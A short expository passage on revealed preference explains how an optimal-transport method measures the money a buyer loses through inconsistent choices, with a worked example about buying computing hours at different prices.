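When the choices involve prices, we can measure the loss directly. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) proposes adding up all the money that a trader could extract by rearranging a consumer's purchases. Suppose an agent buys three hours of computing time on a day when an hour costs $2, and one hour on a day when it costs $1. It spends $7. Buying one hour at the high price and three at the low price would have cost $5, so the loss is $2, unless the agent had more work to do on the expensive day.
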